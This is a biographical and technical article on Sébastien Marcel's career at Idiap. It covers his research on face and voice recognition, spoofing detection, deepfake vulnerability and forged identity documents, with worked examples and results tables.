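# Sébastien Marcel: career and work in biometrics security

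## Education, doctoral work and early years at Idiap, 1995 to 2010

Sébastien Marcel is a French and Swiss computer scientist who studies the security of biometric systems, which recognise people by their face, voice or other bodily traits. He heads the Biometrics Security and Privacy group at the Idiap Research Institute in Martigny, Switzerland, and is a professor at the University of Lausanne. He lists his subjects on his professional page, *Prof. Sébastien Marcel*, as face, speaker and vein recognition, detecting attacks on such systems, including deepfakes, and protecting the biometric data they store. Most of the public record of his career comes from Marcel himself, chiefly from his CV on Idiap's website (Marcel, 2026).

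### How biometric verification works

In biometric verification, or authentication, a person claims an identity and a system checks the claim. At enrolment, a camera, microphone or other sensor records a sample, and software turns it into a template, a set of numbers that describes the face, voice or vein pattern. The system stores the template under the person's name. When someone later claims that name, they give a new sample. The software computes the same kind of numbers from it and compares them with the template to produce a similarity score. The system accepts the claim if the score reaches a threshold the operator has set, and otherwise rejects it. In identification, the person claims no identity, and the system searches all its templates for the best match.

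No threshold works perfectly, because one face gives different numbers in different light and two people can look alike. The false acceptance rate is the share of impostor attempts that the system accepts. The false rejection rate is the share of genuine attempts that it rejects. A higher threshold keeps out more impostors and also turns away more genuine users. Suppose that a tester runs 200 genuine and 1,000 impostor attempts through a face recognition system whose scores go from 0 to 1:

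| Threshold | Impostors accepted | False acceptance rate | Genuine users rejected | False rejection rate | Half total error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100 of 1,000 | 10% | 4 of 200 | 2% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 40 of 1,000 | 4% | 8 of 200 | 4% | 4% |
| 0.6 | 10 of 1,000 | 1% | 20 of 200 | 10% | 5.5% |

The half total error rate is the average of the false acceptance and false rejection rates at one fixed threshold, so at 0.6 it is (1% + 10%) / 2 = 5.5%. The equal error rate is the error at the threshold where the two rates are equal. In this example, it is 4%, at a threshold of 0.5. It is a convenient single number, but finding that exact threshold requires knowing the right answers for the test data. Researchers who want a more realistic test therefore choose the threshold on one set of recordings, keep it fixed, and report the half total error rate on another set.

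These figures depend on what the impostors do. In an ordinary test, they present their own faces. An impostor who instead holds up a printed photograph of the enrolled person is making a presentation attack, also called spoofing, and the software compares the template with a picture of the same face. If 70 of 100 such attempts succeed at the threshold of 0.5, the false acceptance rate for photo attacks is 70%, compared with 4% in the ordinary test.

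### Degrees and doctoral research

Marcel's CV lists a master's degree in computer science from the University of Limoges (1995), a further degree in artificial intelligence from Université Paul Sabatier in Toulouse (1996) and a doctorate in signal processing and telecommunications from Université de Rennes I (2000). Christian Roux directed the doctorate, according to Marcel's profile page at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. Marcel did the research at CNET, France Telecom's research centre, where he worked as an engineer from 1997 to 2000. His CV lists the employer under its later name, Orange Labs.

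His thesis, *Une approche générative neuro-markovienne du traitement de séquences d'images*, is about recognizing static and dynamic hand gestures. Two conference papers he wrote at CNET's site in Lannion give examples of this work.

The static problem is to recognise a posture, the shape of the hand in a single image. Marcel's 1999 paper *Hand Posture Recognition in a Body-Face centered space* extended LISTEN, a CNET system that found and followed a user's face in live video. The software estimated the user's height from the height of the face, then used standard body proportions to lay out a space around the user with several "active windows". When a skin-coloured patch entered a window, neural networks, one for each posture, checked it for a hand. Marcel took the type of network from earlier work on face detection. Each network was trained to reproduce an image of a hand unchanged and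 to turn any other image into an average of the hand images nearest to it. The system then used an image's distance from the set of hand images to decide whether it showed a hand.

On his own test images, with six postures, the mean detection rate was 93.4% against plain backgrounds and 76.1% against cluttered ones. On a public benchmark, with four postures, the rates were 93.7% and 84.4%. False alarms were rare, about one in 27,800 tests on pictures without hands. But a window of 20 by 20 pixels fits into a video frame of 384 by 288 pixels in some 98,000 positions, so searching the whole frame at just one scale would still produce three or four false alarms. Searching only the active windows reduces that number.

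For moving gestures, Marcel, Bernier and colleagues, in *Hand Gesture Recognition using Input–Output Hidden Markov Models* (2000), set out to tell pointing movements from commands such as grasping, clicking or rotating. They represented each gesture as the path of the hand's skin-coloured patch: a series of positions with the time elapsed between them. A hidden Markov model treats such a series as the trace of a process that moves between a few unseen states. In the input–output version, an invention of Yoshua Bengio and Paolo Frasconi, each state has two neural networks. One computes from the current observation the probability φᵢⱼ(t) of passing from state j to state i. The other computes that state's own output, gⱼ(t). The model updates the probability of being in each state as

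pᵢ(t) = Σⱼ φᵢⱼ(t) · pⱼ(t − 1)

and its overall output is the average of the states' outputs, weighted by those probabilities:

y(t) = Σⱼ pⱼ(t) · gⱼ(t).

The target was 1 for pointing and 0 for a command. Because the states are hidden, training alternated between estimating them from the current networks and adjusting the networks to fit the estimates.

In the team's tests, the model correctly classified 97.6% of 57 pointing gestures and 98.9% of 99 commands. An ordinary neural network, which needed every gesture stretched or shrunk to 16 observations, reached 98.2% and 98.9%. The difference on pointing amounts to less than one gesture, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer either method. The Markov model, however, accepted gestures of any length and could separate the two classes after 60% of the movement. Both methods failed on the movement of the hand back to rest, which was not in the training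 data. Marcel and colleagues therefore proposed a separate measure of how likely the observed path was under the model, so that the system could distinguish unfamiliar movements from those it had learned. The tests covered only two classes and 156 gestures, so the results show only feasibility.

### Arrival at Idiap and the move to faces

Idiap, a non-profit research institute with close ties to EPFL, was founded in 1991. Sources differ on when Marcel joined. His current CV lists him as a research scientist there from 2001, but an older Idiap page, *Sébastien Marcel*, lists him as a researcher from 2000. EPFL also lists a postdoctoral post between his engineering job and his post as research scientist. Both dates could be right if he held the postdoctoral post at Idiap from late 2000, but EPFL's entry gives no year or place for it.

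Marcel continued his work on gesture recognition at Idiap, and France Telecom continued to fund it. From 2001 to 2005 the company paid €126,000 for GHOST, a project on recognising hand gestures by tracking the user. Marcel's survey of the field, *Gestures for Multi-Modal Interfaces* (2002), begins with the role of gestures in human communication and then covers techniques for recognising them. In *Recognition of Isolated Complex Mono- and Bi-manual 3D Hand Gestures*, Just, Bernier and Marcel (2004) moved from flat paths to three-dimensional ones and from one hand to two. They also objected that most earlier studies had tried only small vocabularies of gestures. Olivier Bernier had been Marcel's co-author at CNET. Agnès Just was a doctoral student at EPFL, advised by Marcel and Hervé Bourlard of Idiap, whose thesis (Just, 2007) provided two gesture databases and compared two leading methods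 on them.

Marcel took up biometrics alongside this work. France Telecom also funded a €100,000 project on biometric signatures in 2004, and in the same year the Swiss National Science Foundation began to support his research on statistical models for face authentication. The foundation awarded further grants in 2007 for face detection and for the joint use of face and voice. Moving from hands to faces was a small technical step. At CNET he had used skin colour to find both in video, and in 2002 he and Samy Bengio published a paper on improving face verification with skin colour information.

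Much of the face work relied on Gaussian mixture models, which describe how measurements are distributed as a sum of bell curves. Speaker recognition had used them before. In the usual arrangement, the software cuts the face into small blocks and takes measurements X from each. One model describes the blocks of many people, and a second describes those of the person whose identity is at stake. The score is the difference

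log p(X | claimed person) − log p(X | people in general),

so it rises when the claimed identity explains the picture better than a random stranger would. Since a new user may provide only a few pictures, the software makes the personal model by shifting the general one towards them, a procedure known as maximum a posteriori adaptation. Features with little data behind them stay close to the general model.

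With Yann Rodriguez, a doctoral student, Marcel also tried local binary patterns. This technique compares each pixel with its neighbours, records which are brighter, and counts the resulting patterns in each region of the face. His group later used the same patterns to detect spoofing. In 2004 he co-authored two comparisons of face authentication methods from several laboratories, both on the BANCA database. By 2009 he had co-authored a paper on attacking a face verification system by hill climbing, in which the attacker repeatedly alters an input and keeps the changes that raise the score.

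### Brainwaves and Torchvision

In 2007, Marcel and José del R. Millán published a study in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* that applied the Gaussian mixture method to electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. According to Marcel, the little earlier work on EEG biometrics had mostly dealt with identification. He and Millán studied authentication, which checks whether a recording fits the person someone claims to be. Adaptation was attractive because it could work with a single training session per user. In their experiments, some mental tasks were more suitable than others for telling people apart.

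He counts 581 citations for the paper, which is good evidence that others took up the question. In his CV, he takes as a premise that earlier studies had shown every individual's brainwave pattern to be unique. A verification experiment on a limited group of volunteers can show that their recordings differ enough to be useful, but uniqueness across a population is a much stronger claim. The method may also be impractical, since a user has to wear electrodes and perform a set mental task to log in.

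In 2010, Marcel and Rodriguez presented Torchvision at the ACM Multimedia conference. It was the machine-vision package for Torch 3, a machine learning library in C++. Torch 3 already contained neural networks, Gaussian mixture models, hidden Markov models and other learning algorithms, but its users needed a way to get images into them. Torchvision added standard image-processing operations and passed the results directly to those algorithms. Torch 3 and Torchvision were both free to use under a BSD licence.

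PyTorch, a Python library widely used for deep learning, also has an image package called torchvision. PyTorch takes its name from the Torch line of software, but it came out several years after the 2010 paper, and its torchvision is a separate package with its own code. Marcel does not claim it in his CV. Citation counts for the 2010 paper may include citations meant for the PyTorch package, because PyTorch users looking for a publication on torchvision can easily find this paper and cite it.

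### MOBIO, 2008 to 2010

MOBIO (Mobile Biometry) was the first European project that Marcel coordinated. It aimed to verify people on a mobile phone by face and voice together. He first submitted the proposal in 2004, expecting mobile biometrics to become mainstream, but the European Union did not fund it until 2007. Many people now unlock their phones with a face or fingerprint, as he expected, though this does not show how much MOBIO contributed to the change.

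Biometric recognition is harder on a phone than in a laboratory because people hold phones at odd angles, in poor light and in noisy places, and cameras and microphones vary between devices. A recording made at enrolment may therefore differ from a later one for reasons unrelated to the person. In 2010 Marcel shared the best scientific paper award at the International Conference on Pattern Recognition for work with Norman Poh and others on adapting models and scores to changes in device or recording conditions.

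MOBIO had eight partners, two of them companies, and Marcel records €725,000 in funding from the project. It paid for a postdoctoral researcher and two doctoral students in his team. He lists Surrey, Manchester, Avignon, Oulu and Brno University of Technology among the university partners in his European biometrics projects, but does not say which universities took part in which project.

He regards the dataset as one of the project's main results. The partners recorded people in five European countries, and he writes that researchers still use the recordings. The publication list supports this for at least the first few years. A first public evaluation of face and speaker verification under the MOBIO name appeared in 2010, with authors from many laboratories. In 2013, three years after the funding ended, another large group published a speaker verification evaluation on the MOBIO database.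 Euresearch, the Swiss network that advises on European research funding, gave Marcel its Coordinator Award for the project in 2010, the year he became head of the biometrics group.

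## Research on spoofing and the growth of the Biometrics Security and Privacy group

It is unclear from the public record whether Marcel founded the Biometrics Security and Privacy group or took it over when he became its head. In an interview that Idiap published about 20 years after he arrived there, he said that "in 2010, we created the biometrics research group". That would make him a founder, but it is his own account.

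In April 2026, Marcel counted 14 doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and other non-permanent researchers in the group. Idiap's *Biometrics Security & Privacy* page lists 17 people besides him, perhaps because the list includes permanent staff or dates from another month.

His CV puts the funding he has secured for Idiap at more than CHF 15 million in one place and more than CHF 14 million in two others. The lower figure is probably older, since it appears beside a statement that he has led the group for "nearly 15 years", and the higher one beside "nearly 16 years". Both totals include overheads and projects that other people led. The money came from Swiss and European funding bodies, two American research agencies (IARPA and DARPA), foundations and companies.

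### TABULA RASA, 2010 to 2014

Marcel coordinated TABULA RASA, a European project on spoofing. In a set of slides titled *TABULA RASA*, Marcel (2012) distinguished indirect attacks, in which an intruder hacks into the system, from direct attacks, or spoofing. Spoofing requires no access to the software, so protecting the computer does not prevent it. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the problem was urgent because researchers had recently shown that face and fingerprint systems were vulnerable.

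The project had 12 partners in seven countries. Besides Idiap, the partners were the universities of Oulu, Southampton and Cagliari, the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid, the French research institute EURECOM, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Centre for Science, Society and Citizenship in Italy, and four companies: Morpho, KeyLemon, BIOMETRY.com and Starlab Barcelona. The EU contributed €4.4 million and the partners €1.6 million, according to Biometric Update's *TABULA RASA consortium gets EU funding to research biometric spoofing*. Marcel lists €982,000 for Idiap, and this money paid for two postdoctoral researchers and a doctoral student in his group.

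The partners planned to measure how vulnerable each trait was and then develop countermeasures. A system can look for signs of life or forgery in the sample, use an extra sensor, or ask the user to respond to a prompt. It can also combine several traits, or use one that may be harder to imitate, such as gait, veins or heartbeat.

This work required recordings of attacks. TABULA RASA's *ICAO biometric databases of spoofing attacks* describes the project's datasets of fingerprints, irises and several kinds of face image. A companion report, *Non-ICAO Biometric Databases of Spoofing Attacks*, adds brainwaves and combinations such as face with voice. The partners kept the vein data confidential. For each trait, they defined one test with ordinary users and another with attacks, so that researchers could measure how vulnerable a system was and how much a countermeasure helped.

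In June 2013 the partners held two competitions at the International Conference on Biometrics in Madrid. Idiap organised the one on detecting fake faces, and the University of Cagliari and Clarkson University organised the one on detecting fake fingerprints. Each attracted about ten participants. In *Final dissemination activities*, Marcialis (2013) concluded that fingerprint spoofing was still an open problem but that detection algorithms countered face spoofing well.

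The project's Spoofing Challenge, also in 2013, casts doubt on the conclusion about faces. The partners set up face, voice and fingerprint systems with countermeasures and invited people to fool them with attacks they had invented themselves, whereas the competition had tested detectors on attacks recorded in advance. Participants entered nine attacks, six on faces and three on fingerprints. The winner used make-up to resemble an enrolled person, and the system accepted her as that person. Checks for signs of life did not help because the attack used a live person's face.

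Marcialis counted 17 journal papers and 61 conference papers from the TABULA RASA project by December 2013. He also calculated that the yearly number of works on biometric spoofing had risen by 2,400%, using Google Scholar's counts of 3,940 results for 2000–2009 and 3,840 for 2010–2013. However, he gave the first yearly average as 38 instead of 394. The second average is 960, so the increase was about 144%, though the counts cannot show how much of it was due to the project.

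Marcel describes his group as a pioneer in detecting face presentation attacks and TABULA RASA as the first large project to study spoofing across several biometric traits. The group started early, but the field already existed. Other researchers had published a method for detecting fake faces in 2004, and the fingerprint competition series began in 2009.

### REPLAY-ATTACK and the 2012 paper

The project's best-documented work on faces is *On the Effectiveness of Local Binary Patterns in Face Anti-spoofing* (2012), which Marcel wrote with Ivana Chingovska, his doctoral student, and André Anjos, a researcher in his group. The paper introduced a public dataset called REPLAY-ATTACK and used it to test a simple method of detecting spoofing.

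The dataset has 1,200 short videos of 50 people, 200 genuine and 1,000 of attacks. The attacks use printed photographs (200 videos), a phone screen (400) or a tablet screen (400). The operator held the photograph or device by hand in half of the attacks and fixed it to a stand in the other half. The team filmed under two conditions, one with a plain background and artificial light and the other with a cluttered background and daylight. They divided the people at random into groups for training, for setting the threshold and for testing, so that a detector could not score well just by recognizing faces from the training videos.

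Before testing any defence, Chingovska and colleagues checked that the attacks worked. They built a face recognition system from Gaussian mixture models, which Marcel had used since the early 2000s, and set its threshold at the equal error rate. The system accepted just over 82% of the attacks.

Their detector relies on texture. Skin reflects and scatters light differently from paper or a screen, so a picture of a picture may differ from a live face in its fine detail. Local binary patterns, which Marcel had already tried in his earlier work on faces, turn that detail into numbers, one pixel at a time. Take this patch of nine pixels, where higher numbers are brighter:

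| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 90 | 120 | 130 |
| Centre | 70 | 100 | 125 |
| Bottom | 60 | 80 | 110 |

The software compares each of the eight outer pixels with the middle one, which has a value of 100. It writes 1 if the outer pixel is at least as bright and 0 if it is darker. Going clockwise from the top left, the values 90, 120, 130, 125, 110, 80, 60 and 70 give 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. As a binary number, 01111000 is 64 + 32 + 16 + 8 = 120, so the middle pixel gets the label 120. Making all nine pixels brighter by 20 would not change the label, because it depends only on the differences between them.

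There are 256 possible labels. The detector uses a shorter version that keeps only "uniform" patterns, those with at most two changes between 0 and 1 around the circle. The pattern above has two. If the bottom-left pixel were 105 instead of 60, the pattern would be 01111010, which has four changes and is not uniform. Each of the 58 uniform patterns has its own category and all the others share one, making 59 categories. The software finds the face, scales it to 64 by 64 pixels, labels the pixels and records how often each category occurs. The detector uses only these 59 frequencies to assess the face.

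The team tried three ways of deciding from these frequencies whether a face was genuine. The simplest was to average the frequencies of the genuine training faces and measure how far a new face was from that average. In its usual form, this chi-squared distance is

χ² = Σᵢ (hᵢ − rᵢ)² / (hᵢ + rᵢ),

where hᵢ is the frequency of category i in the new face and rᵢ its average in genuine faces. They did not make an average for the attacks, which were too varied for one to represent them. The other two methods learned from both genuine and attack examples. Linear discriminant analysis finds the weighted sum of the frequencies that best separates the two groups, and a support vector machine can draw a curved boundary between them. For comparison, the team also rebuilt a method by Jukka Määttä and colleagues at the University of Oulu, which computes several kinds of local binary pattern and uses 833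 numbers per face.

| Method | Numbers per face | Half total error rate on REPLAY-ATTACK |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared distance | 59 | 34.0% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 59 | 17.2% |
| Support vector machine | 59 | 15.2% |
| Määttä's features with a support vector machine | 833 | 13.9% |

The chi-squared method had worked very well on printed photographs in an earlier competition, so its poor result here suggests that attacks with screens were harder to detect. The support vector machine did better, but at 15.2% it would still inconvenience genuine users and let some attacks through. It was also slow, because it had to compare each new face with 25,717 stored training examples. Dividing the face into nine blocks and analysing each separately did not change the chi-squared result.

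Chingovska and colleagues then applied the method to two older datasets. NUAA covers 15 people and has only printed photographs, while CASIA-FASD has printed photographs and videos. The support vector machine's error was 19.0% on NUAA and 18.2% on CASIA-FASD. The team trained a new detector on each dataset, so the results show that the method can be used on other data, but not that a detector trained on one dataset works on another.

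The results on NUAA also showed how easily a test can mislead. The database has no separate recordings for setting the threshold, so the team set aside part of the training images for this. The error was 0.11% on those images but 19.0% on the test images.

The authors concluded that no single property distinguishes every attack from a live face. They proposed either building a separate detector for each type of attack or modelling genuine faces so well that no attack would fit the model.

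### Bob and BEAT

When Chingovska and colleagues rebuilt Määttä's method, they got an error of 13.2% on NUAA, although Määttä and colleagues had reported 2.5%. The error fell to 4.2% when they used numbers sent by the Oulu researchers, whose own software had computed them from the images. The team needed these numbers to trace the difference to a rounding problem in Oulu's code, which gave wrong labels to about 4% of the pixels in some images. They could not explain why the faulty labels gave better results.

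Much of what Anjos and Marcel built together was meant to make such checks easier. Anjos came to Idiap in 2010 after working at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and later became head of its biosignal group. In 2011 he and Marcel released PRINT-ATTACK, a dataset of printed-photograph attacks, which REPLAY-ATTACK later extended. Their detector for it compared movement in the face and the background, which tend to move together when someone holds up a photograph but not when a live person moves their head. The detector had a half total error rate of 9.0%.

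In 2012, Anjos, Marcel and four colleagues presented Bob, a free toolbox for signal processing and machine learning. Researchers write their experiments in Python, and faster C++ code does the heavy computation. Bob also includes the test rules for several datasets, such as which recordings to use for training and which for testing, so laboratories can run the same test without interpreting a written description. The code for the 2012 spoofing paper is an add-on to Bob.

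Face and fingerprint data often cannot be shared, and sharing code does not help without the data. BEAT (Biometrics Evaluation and Testing), a European project that Marcel coordinated from 2012 to 2016, addressed this with an online platform. Users assemble an experiment from blocks of code and run it on the platform, which keeps the data private. Others can then rerun the experiment or replace one block to compare two algorithms. Marcel lists ten partners, four national agencies and €959,000 in funding for Idiap. He and Anjos filed patent applications for the platform. It later became a general tool for computational research, and Idiap used it in AI4EU, a European project to make AI tools available on demand.

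### Standards, certification and companies

Companies that buy a biometric product need to know how well it resists spoofing, and need different laboratories to measure this the same way. ISO/IEC 30107 is the international standard for presentation attack detection. According to Marcel, BEAT contributed to its first part, published in 2016, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that promotes passwordless login, used that part to create its certification scheme for biometric products.

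In the Idiap interview, Marcel said that his career had allowed him "to create a standard". His example was the tools and datasets from TABULA RASA and BEAT, which he said were still references. That is correct for REPLAY-ATTACK and Bob, which researchers were still using in 2026. The claim would be too strong if applied to ISO/IEC 30107, because committees of experts from many countries write such standards. Even within TABULA RASA, a Morpho employee, Revelin, wrote the report on standards, *Standards for security evaluation under spoofing attacks* (2014).

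The Swiss Center for Biometrics Research and Testing, which Marcel directs, brought this work to the market. According to Biometric Update's *Swiss Center for Biometrics Research and Testing launches*, it opened at Idiap in 2014 to do research, train engineers, transfer technology to industry and test products. Marcel gave the date as 2016 in the interview, but his CV lists public funding for the center of CHF 300,000 in 2014 and CHF 500,000 in 2016. The Canton of Valais and the city of Martigny supported it. Marcel writes that it was the third laboratory in the world to certify biometric products for FIDO. It is also accredited to test products against Android's requirements.

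The face recognition company KeyLemon was a spin-off from the group. In 2010 it worked with Idiap on a CHF 145,000 Swiss project to protect face authentication from replayed recordings, then joined TABULA RASA. By late 2013 TABULA RASA had passed five countermeasures to companies, and KeyLemon had put one of them, for face recognition, into a product, as the security trade publication IFSEC Global reported. KeyLemon worked with Idiap again in 2016 and 2017 on face recognition with depth cameras, which can help tell a flat picture from a head. The sensor manufacturer ams acquired KeyLemon in 2018. Marcel also received $235,000 from Google for work on mobile anti-spoofing in 2015 and 2016.

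### Detection in 2026

The group later moved from local binary patterns to neural networks, and from ordinary cameras to sensors that also record infrared light, heat or depth. Anjith George joined as a postdoctoral researcher in 2017, and in 2019 he and Marcel published DeepPixBiS, a network that learns to classify each part of the face separately as genuine or fake. This makes it more likely to detect small local traces of an attack.

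In July 2026 Lorenz, George and Marcel (2026), in *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, ran the test that the 2012 paper had not: they trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on others. They wanted to know whether large vision models, trained on huge collections of general images, had already learned features that reveal spoofing. They took 24 such models and left them unchanged. Each model turns a face image into a list of numbers, h. The team trained only one small final step, a linear probe, which computes

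p = σ(w · h + b),

where w is a list of weights, b is a constant and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The result, p, is the estimated probability that the face is genuine. Because the probe is so simple, it can succeed only if the model's numbers already separate real faces from fake ones.

The team used REPLAY-ATTACK, CASIA-FASD and two newer datasets, MSU-MFSD and OULU-NPU. They trained on each dataset in turn and tested on all four, which gave four results within a dataset and twelve across datasets. They calculated the error the same way as the half total error rate, so guessing would give an error of about 50%.

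| Detector | Average error, same dataset | Average error, different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| InternViT-6B with a linear probe | 1.6% | 32.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 with a linear probe | 12.6% | 31.6% |
| DeepPixBiS, trained fully for the task | 3.4% | 43.1% |

InternViT-6B, which has 5.5 billion parameters, performed best within a dataset, but across datasets it was no better than CLIP ViT-B/32, which is about 60 times smaller. The clearest example of the problem is DeepPixBiS. After training on REPLAY-ATTACK, it made no errors on that dataset's test images, but its error on the other three datasets was between 47% and 61%, about as bad as guessing. Lorenz and colleagues attribute such failures to differences in cameras, lighting and types of attack. A low error on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to how a detector would perform on a new phone or in a different room.

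The test was deliberately strict. Each detector learned from a single dataset, and the large models could not adapt to the task, so the researchers regard their results as a lower bound on what these models can do. In August 2026, Otroshi Shahreza, Khan and colleagues, including Marcel, fine-tuned such models, adjusting the models themselves with examples of attacks (*Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack*, 2026). The fine-tuned models achieved state-of-the-art results across datasets.

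## Deepfake research with Pavel Korshunov and public statements

A deepfake is a video, image or audio recording in which a neural network has replaced or imitated a person's face or voice. An attacker can display one on a screen in front of a camera, which is called a presentation attack, or feed it directly into the software in place of the camera's signal, which is called an injection attack. Detectors that check for the texture of paper or a screen don't work against injection attacks, because the injected signal contains no such texture.

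Marcel has done most of his deepfake research with Pavel Korshunov, a researcher at Idiap. They had published on voice spoofing by 2017 and then moved to manipulated video. Marcel lists two projects that funded the early work. SAVI (Spotting Audio-Visual Inconsistencies) brought Idiap CHF 380,000 in 2017 and 2018. It was part of a media forensics programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, with SRI International and the University of Amsterdam as partners. The Hasler Foundation, a Swiss funder, then gave CHF 50,000 for VERIFAKE (2018–2020), a project on how vulnerable face recognition is to deepfakes and how to detect them. Marcel was the principal investigator of VERIFAKE but not of SAVI.

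### The 2018 study

In *DeepFakes* (2018), Korshunov and Marcel tested whether face recognition systems accepted deepfakes and whether software could detect them. They said no public dataset of such videos existed, so they made one.

Korshunov and Marcel started from VidTIMIT, a public dataset containing ten videos of each of 43 people reciting short phrases to the camera. They picked 16 pairs of people who looked alike, for example with similar hair or moustaches, and swapped their faces in both directions. The open-source program they used relies on a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces faces and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. For each frame, the trained network produced the other person's face with the same expression, and the program blended it into the picture. They kept the original audio.

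They made every video in two versions. The low-quality version used faces of 64 by 64 pixels, about 200 training frames per person and four hours of training on one graphics processor. The high-quality version used 128 by 128 pixels, about 400 frames and 12 hours. Each version has 320 videos, which makes 640 in total, although the paper gives the total as 620.

The two face recognition systems, VGG and Facenet, were state of the art at the time. The researchers made a template, m, by averaging the numbers from two genuine videos of a person, and compared it with the numbers from a new video, x, using the cosine of the angle between them:

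s = (m · x) / (|m| |x|).

They set the threshold at the equal error rate on genuine videos of the same 32 people, then presented the deepfakes.

| | VGG | Facenet |
|---|---|---|
| Equal error rate, genuine videos | 0.03% | 0.00% |
| False acceptance rate, low-quality deepfakes | 88.75% | 94.38% |
| False acceptance rate, high-quality deepfakes | 85.62% | 95.00% |

Facenet accepted 304 of the 320 high-quality deepfakes. The resemblance within the pairs cannot fully explain this, because Facenet made no errors on the genuine videos. Facenet was the more accurate system in ordinary use but also the easier one to fool, because a system that is good at recognising a face will also recognise a good copy of it.

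Korshunov and Marcel then tested several detectors. One, from their work on audio-visual inconsistencies, compared mouth movements with speech. Another used the raw pixels. The rest used 129 measures of image quality, such as blur, noise and reflections, which researchers had already used to detect spoofing. The last column below gives the share of genuine videos each detector rejected when its threshold let through 10% of the deepfakes.

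| Detector | Deepfakes | Equal error rate | Genuine videos rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lip movement and speech | Low quality | 41.8% | 81.67% |
| Raw pixels, linear discriminant analysis | Low quality | 39.48% | 78.10% |
| Image quality, linear discriminant analysis | Low quality | 20.52% | 66.67% |
| Image quality, support vector machine | Low quality | 3.33% | 0.95% |
| Image quality, support vector machine | High quality | 8.97% | 9.05% |

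The lip detector did little better than guessing because the swapped faces kept the mouth movements of the original speaker, which still matched the sound. The best detector worked well, but its error more than doubled on the better fakes. These figures probably overstate the detectors' accuracy, because the dataset was too small to set aside separate videos for choosing the threshold, and the same program made the fakes for both training and testing.

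The study was an early test of two recognition systems from 2015 against fakes made with one face-swapping program. It showed that face recognition without a separate detector offered almost no protection against this kind of fake. It could not show how well a detector would work on fakes from other programs.

### Human viewers and unfamiliar deepfakes

The 2018 paper called for tests on people, and Korshunov and Marcel carried one out in *Deepfake detection* (2020). *Subjective and objective evaluation of deepfake videos*, which they presented at a conference in 2021, appears to be the published version of that paper.

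Korshunov and Marcel selected 60 deepfakes and the 60 original videos from a large dataset that Facebook had released for a detection competition. They sorted the deepfakes by eye into five groups of 12, from very easy to very difficult to spot. Sixty people at Idiap, including scientists, doctoral students and administrative staff, each watched 40 of the videos and answered "fake", "real" or "I do not know". The researchers discarded the answers of five people who failed simple questions about what they had just watched, which left about 19 answers per video.

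Viewers correctly identified 82.2% of the originals and 71.1% of the deepfakes in the "easy" group, but only 24.5% of the most convincing ones. They rarely chose "I do not know", so they were often confident and wrong. Because these viewers knew they were looking for fakes, Korshunov and Marcel expected people who came across such a video on social media to do considerably worse.

The researchers trained two neural networks, Xception and EfficientNet-B4, once each on deepfakes from Google and once each on another public dataset, Celeb-DF, which produced four detectors. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector gives a random genuine video a better score than a random fake. Guessing gives 50%. On test videos from the dataset it was trained on, each detector scored between 99.99% and 100%. On the 120 Facebook videos, all four did worse than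 the human viewers, who scored 87.47%. The detectors did worst on the fakes that people found easy to spot.

The human score probably reflects the combined answers of about 19 people per video, and a group usually judges better than one person. The score also depends on how many obvious fakes the researchers included. Later studies disagree about whether people or detectors do better. In *Unmasking Illusions*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2024) found that five AI models all clearly beat human viewers on the same 40 videos. In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026), which used newer deepfakes, people still did well, while one of the stronger detectors had an AUC of only 69.38%. Neither people nor detectors are always better, but detectors consistently score lower on unfamiliar fakes than the nearly 100% they reach on familiar ones.

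The likely reason is that a detector learns the traces left by the programs that made its training examples, and other programs leave different traces. In 2021 Korshunov and Marcel published two papers on this problem. In one, with Anubhav Jain, they trained detectors for attribution, which means identifying the method that produced a fake as well as recognising the fake. The other used few-shot learning, in which a detector adapts to a new kind of fake from a handful of examples. Few-shot learning doesn't help against an entirely new method until someone has found and labelled the first examples.

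### Adding the voice

The 2018 deepfakes kept the original sound. In *Vulnerability of Automatic Identity Recognition to Audio-Visual Deepfakes* (2023), Korshunov, Haolin Chen, Philip Garner and Marcel faked the voice as well. They swapped the faces in videos from SWAN, a dataset recorded on mobile devices, and used voice conversion software to make the speech sound like the target's. They then tested a face recognition system based on MobileFaceNet and a speaker recognition system based on ECAPA-TDNN.

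When the team tuned the deepfake models to a particular person, the fakes fooled the face and speaker recognition systems more than 90% of the time. Five years of progress in recognition had not removed the weakness found in 2018. The result also weakens the case for combining face and voice as a defence, since an attacker can now fake both. As in 2018, the test covered only recognition, so it does not show how often the fakes would fool a product that also tries to detect attacks.

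### Forged identity documents

Banks and other companies often let new customers prove their identity online by photographing an identity document and taking a selfie. An attacker can use AI tools to change the portrait or the text in the photograph and inject the altered image. Researchers had few good datasets for studying this, because the law restricts tampering with official documents and publishing personal data. Several existing datasets used official specimens with the word "specimen" digitally erased, so even their "genuine" images were altered.

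In *FantasyID*, Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) got around this by inventing the documents. They designed 13 card templates in ten languages and filled them with real faces and made-up personal details. They printed 362 plastic cards and captured each with two phones and an office scanner, which gave 1,086 genuine images. They then used AI tools to swap faces and rewrite text in the images.

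The team tested four existing forgery detectors without retraining them. They set each detector's threshold to accept 10% of forgeries in a validation set, then kept that threshold for the test set. On the test set, the detectors accepted 4.0% to 8.3% of forgeries but rejected 47.7% to 92.7% of genuine cards. The paper's abstract describes the rejection rate as "close to 50% across the board", which fits only the best detector, MMFusion. MMFusion and a related detector, TruFor, separated genuine from forged cards well overall, with AUCs of 94.4% and 93.5%, but their thresholds did not suit the test cards. Both also did badly when only the face had changed, with AUCs of 61.5% and 55.8%.

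The dataset was the training data for a public competition, which Korshunov, Vidit and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepID Challenge of Detecting Synthetic Manipulations in ID Documents*. Idiap organised it with PXL Vision, a Swiss identity verification company. More than 100 participants registered and 26 teams submitted working software. The organisers tested the software on FantasyID cards and on 20,000 images of real identity documents, both genuine and altered, which the teams never saw.

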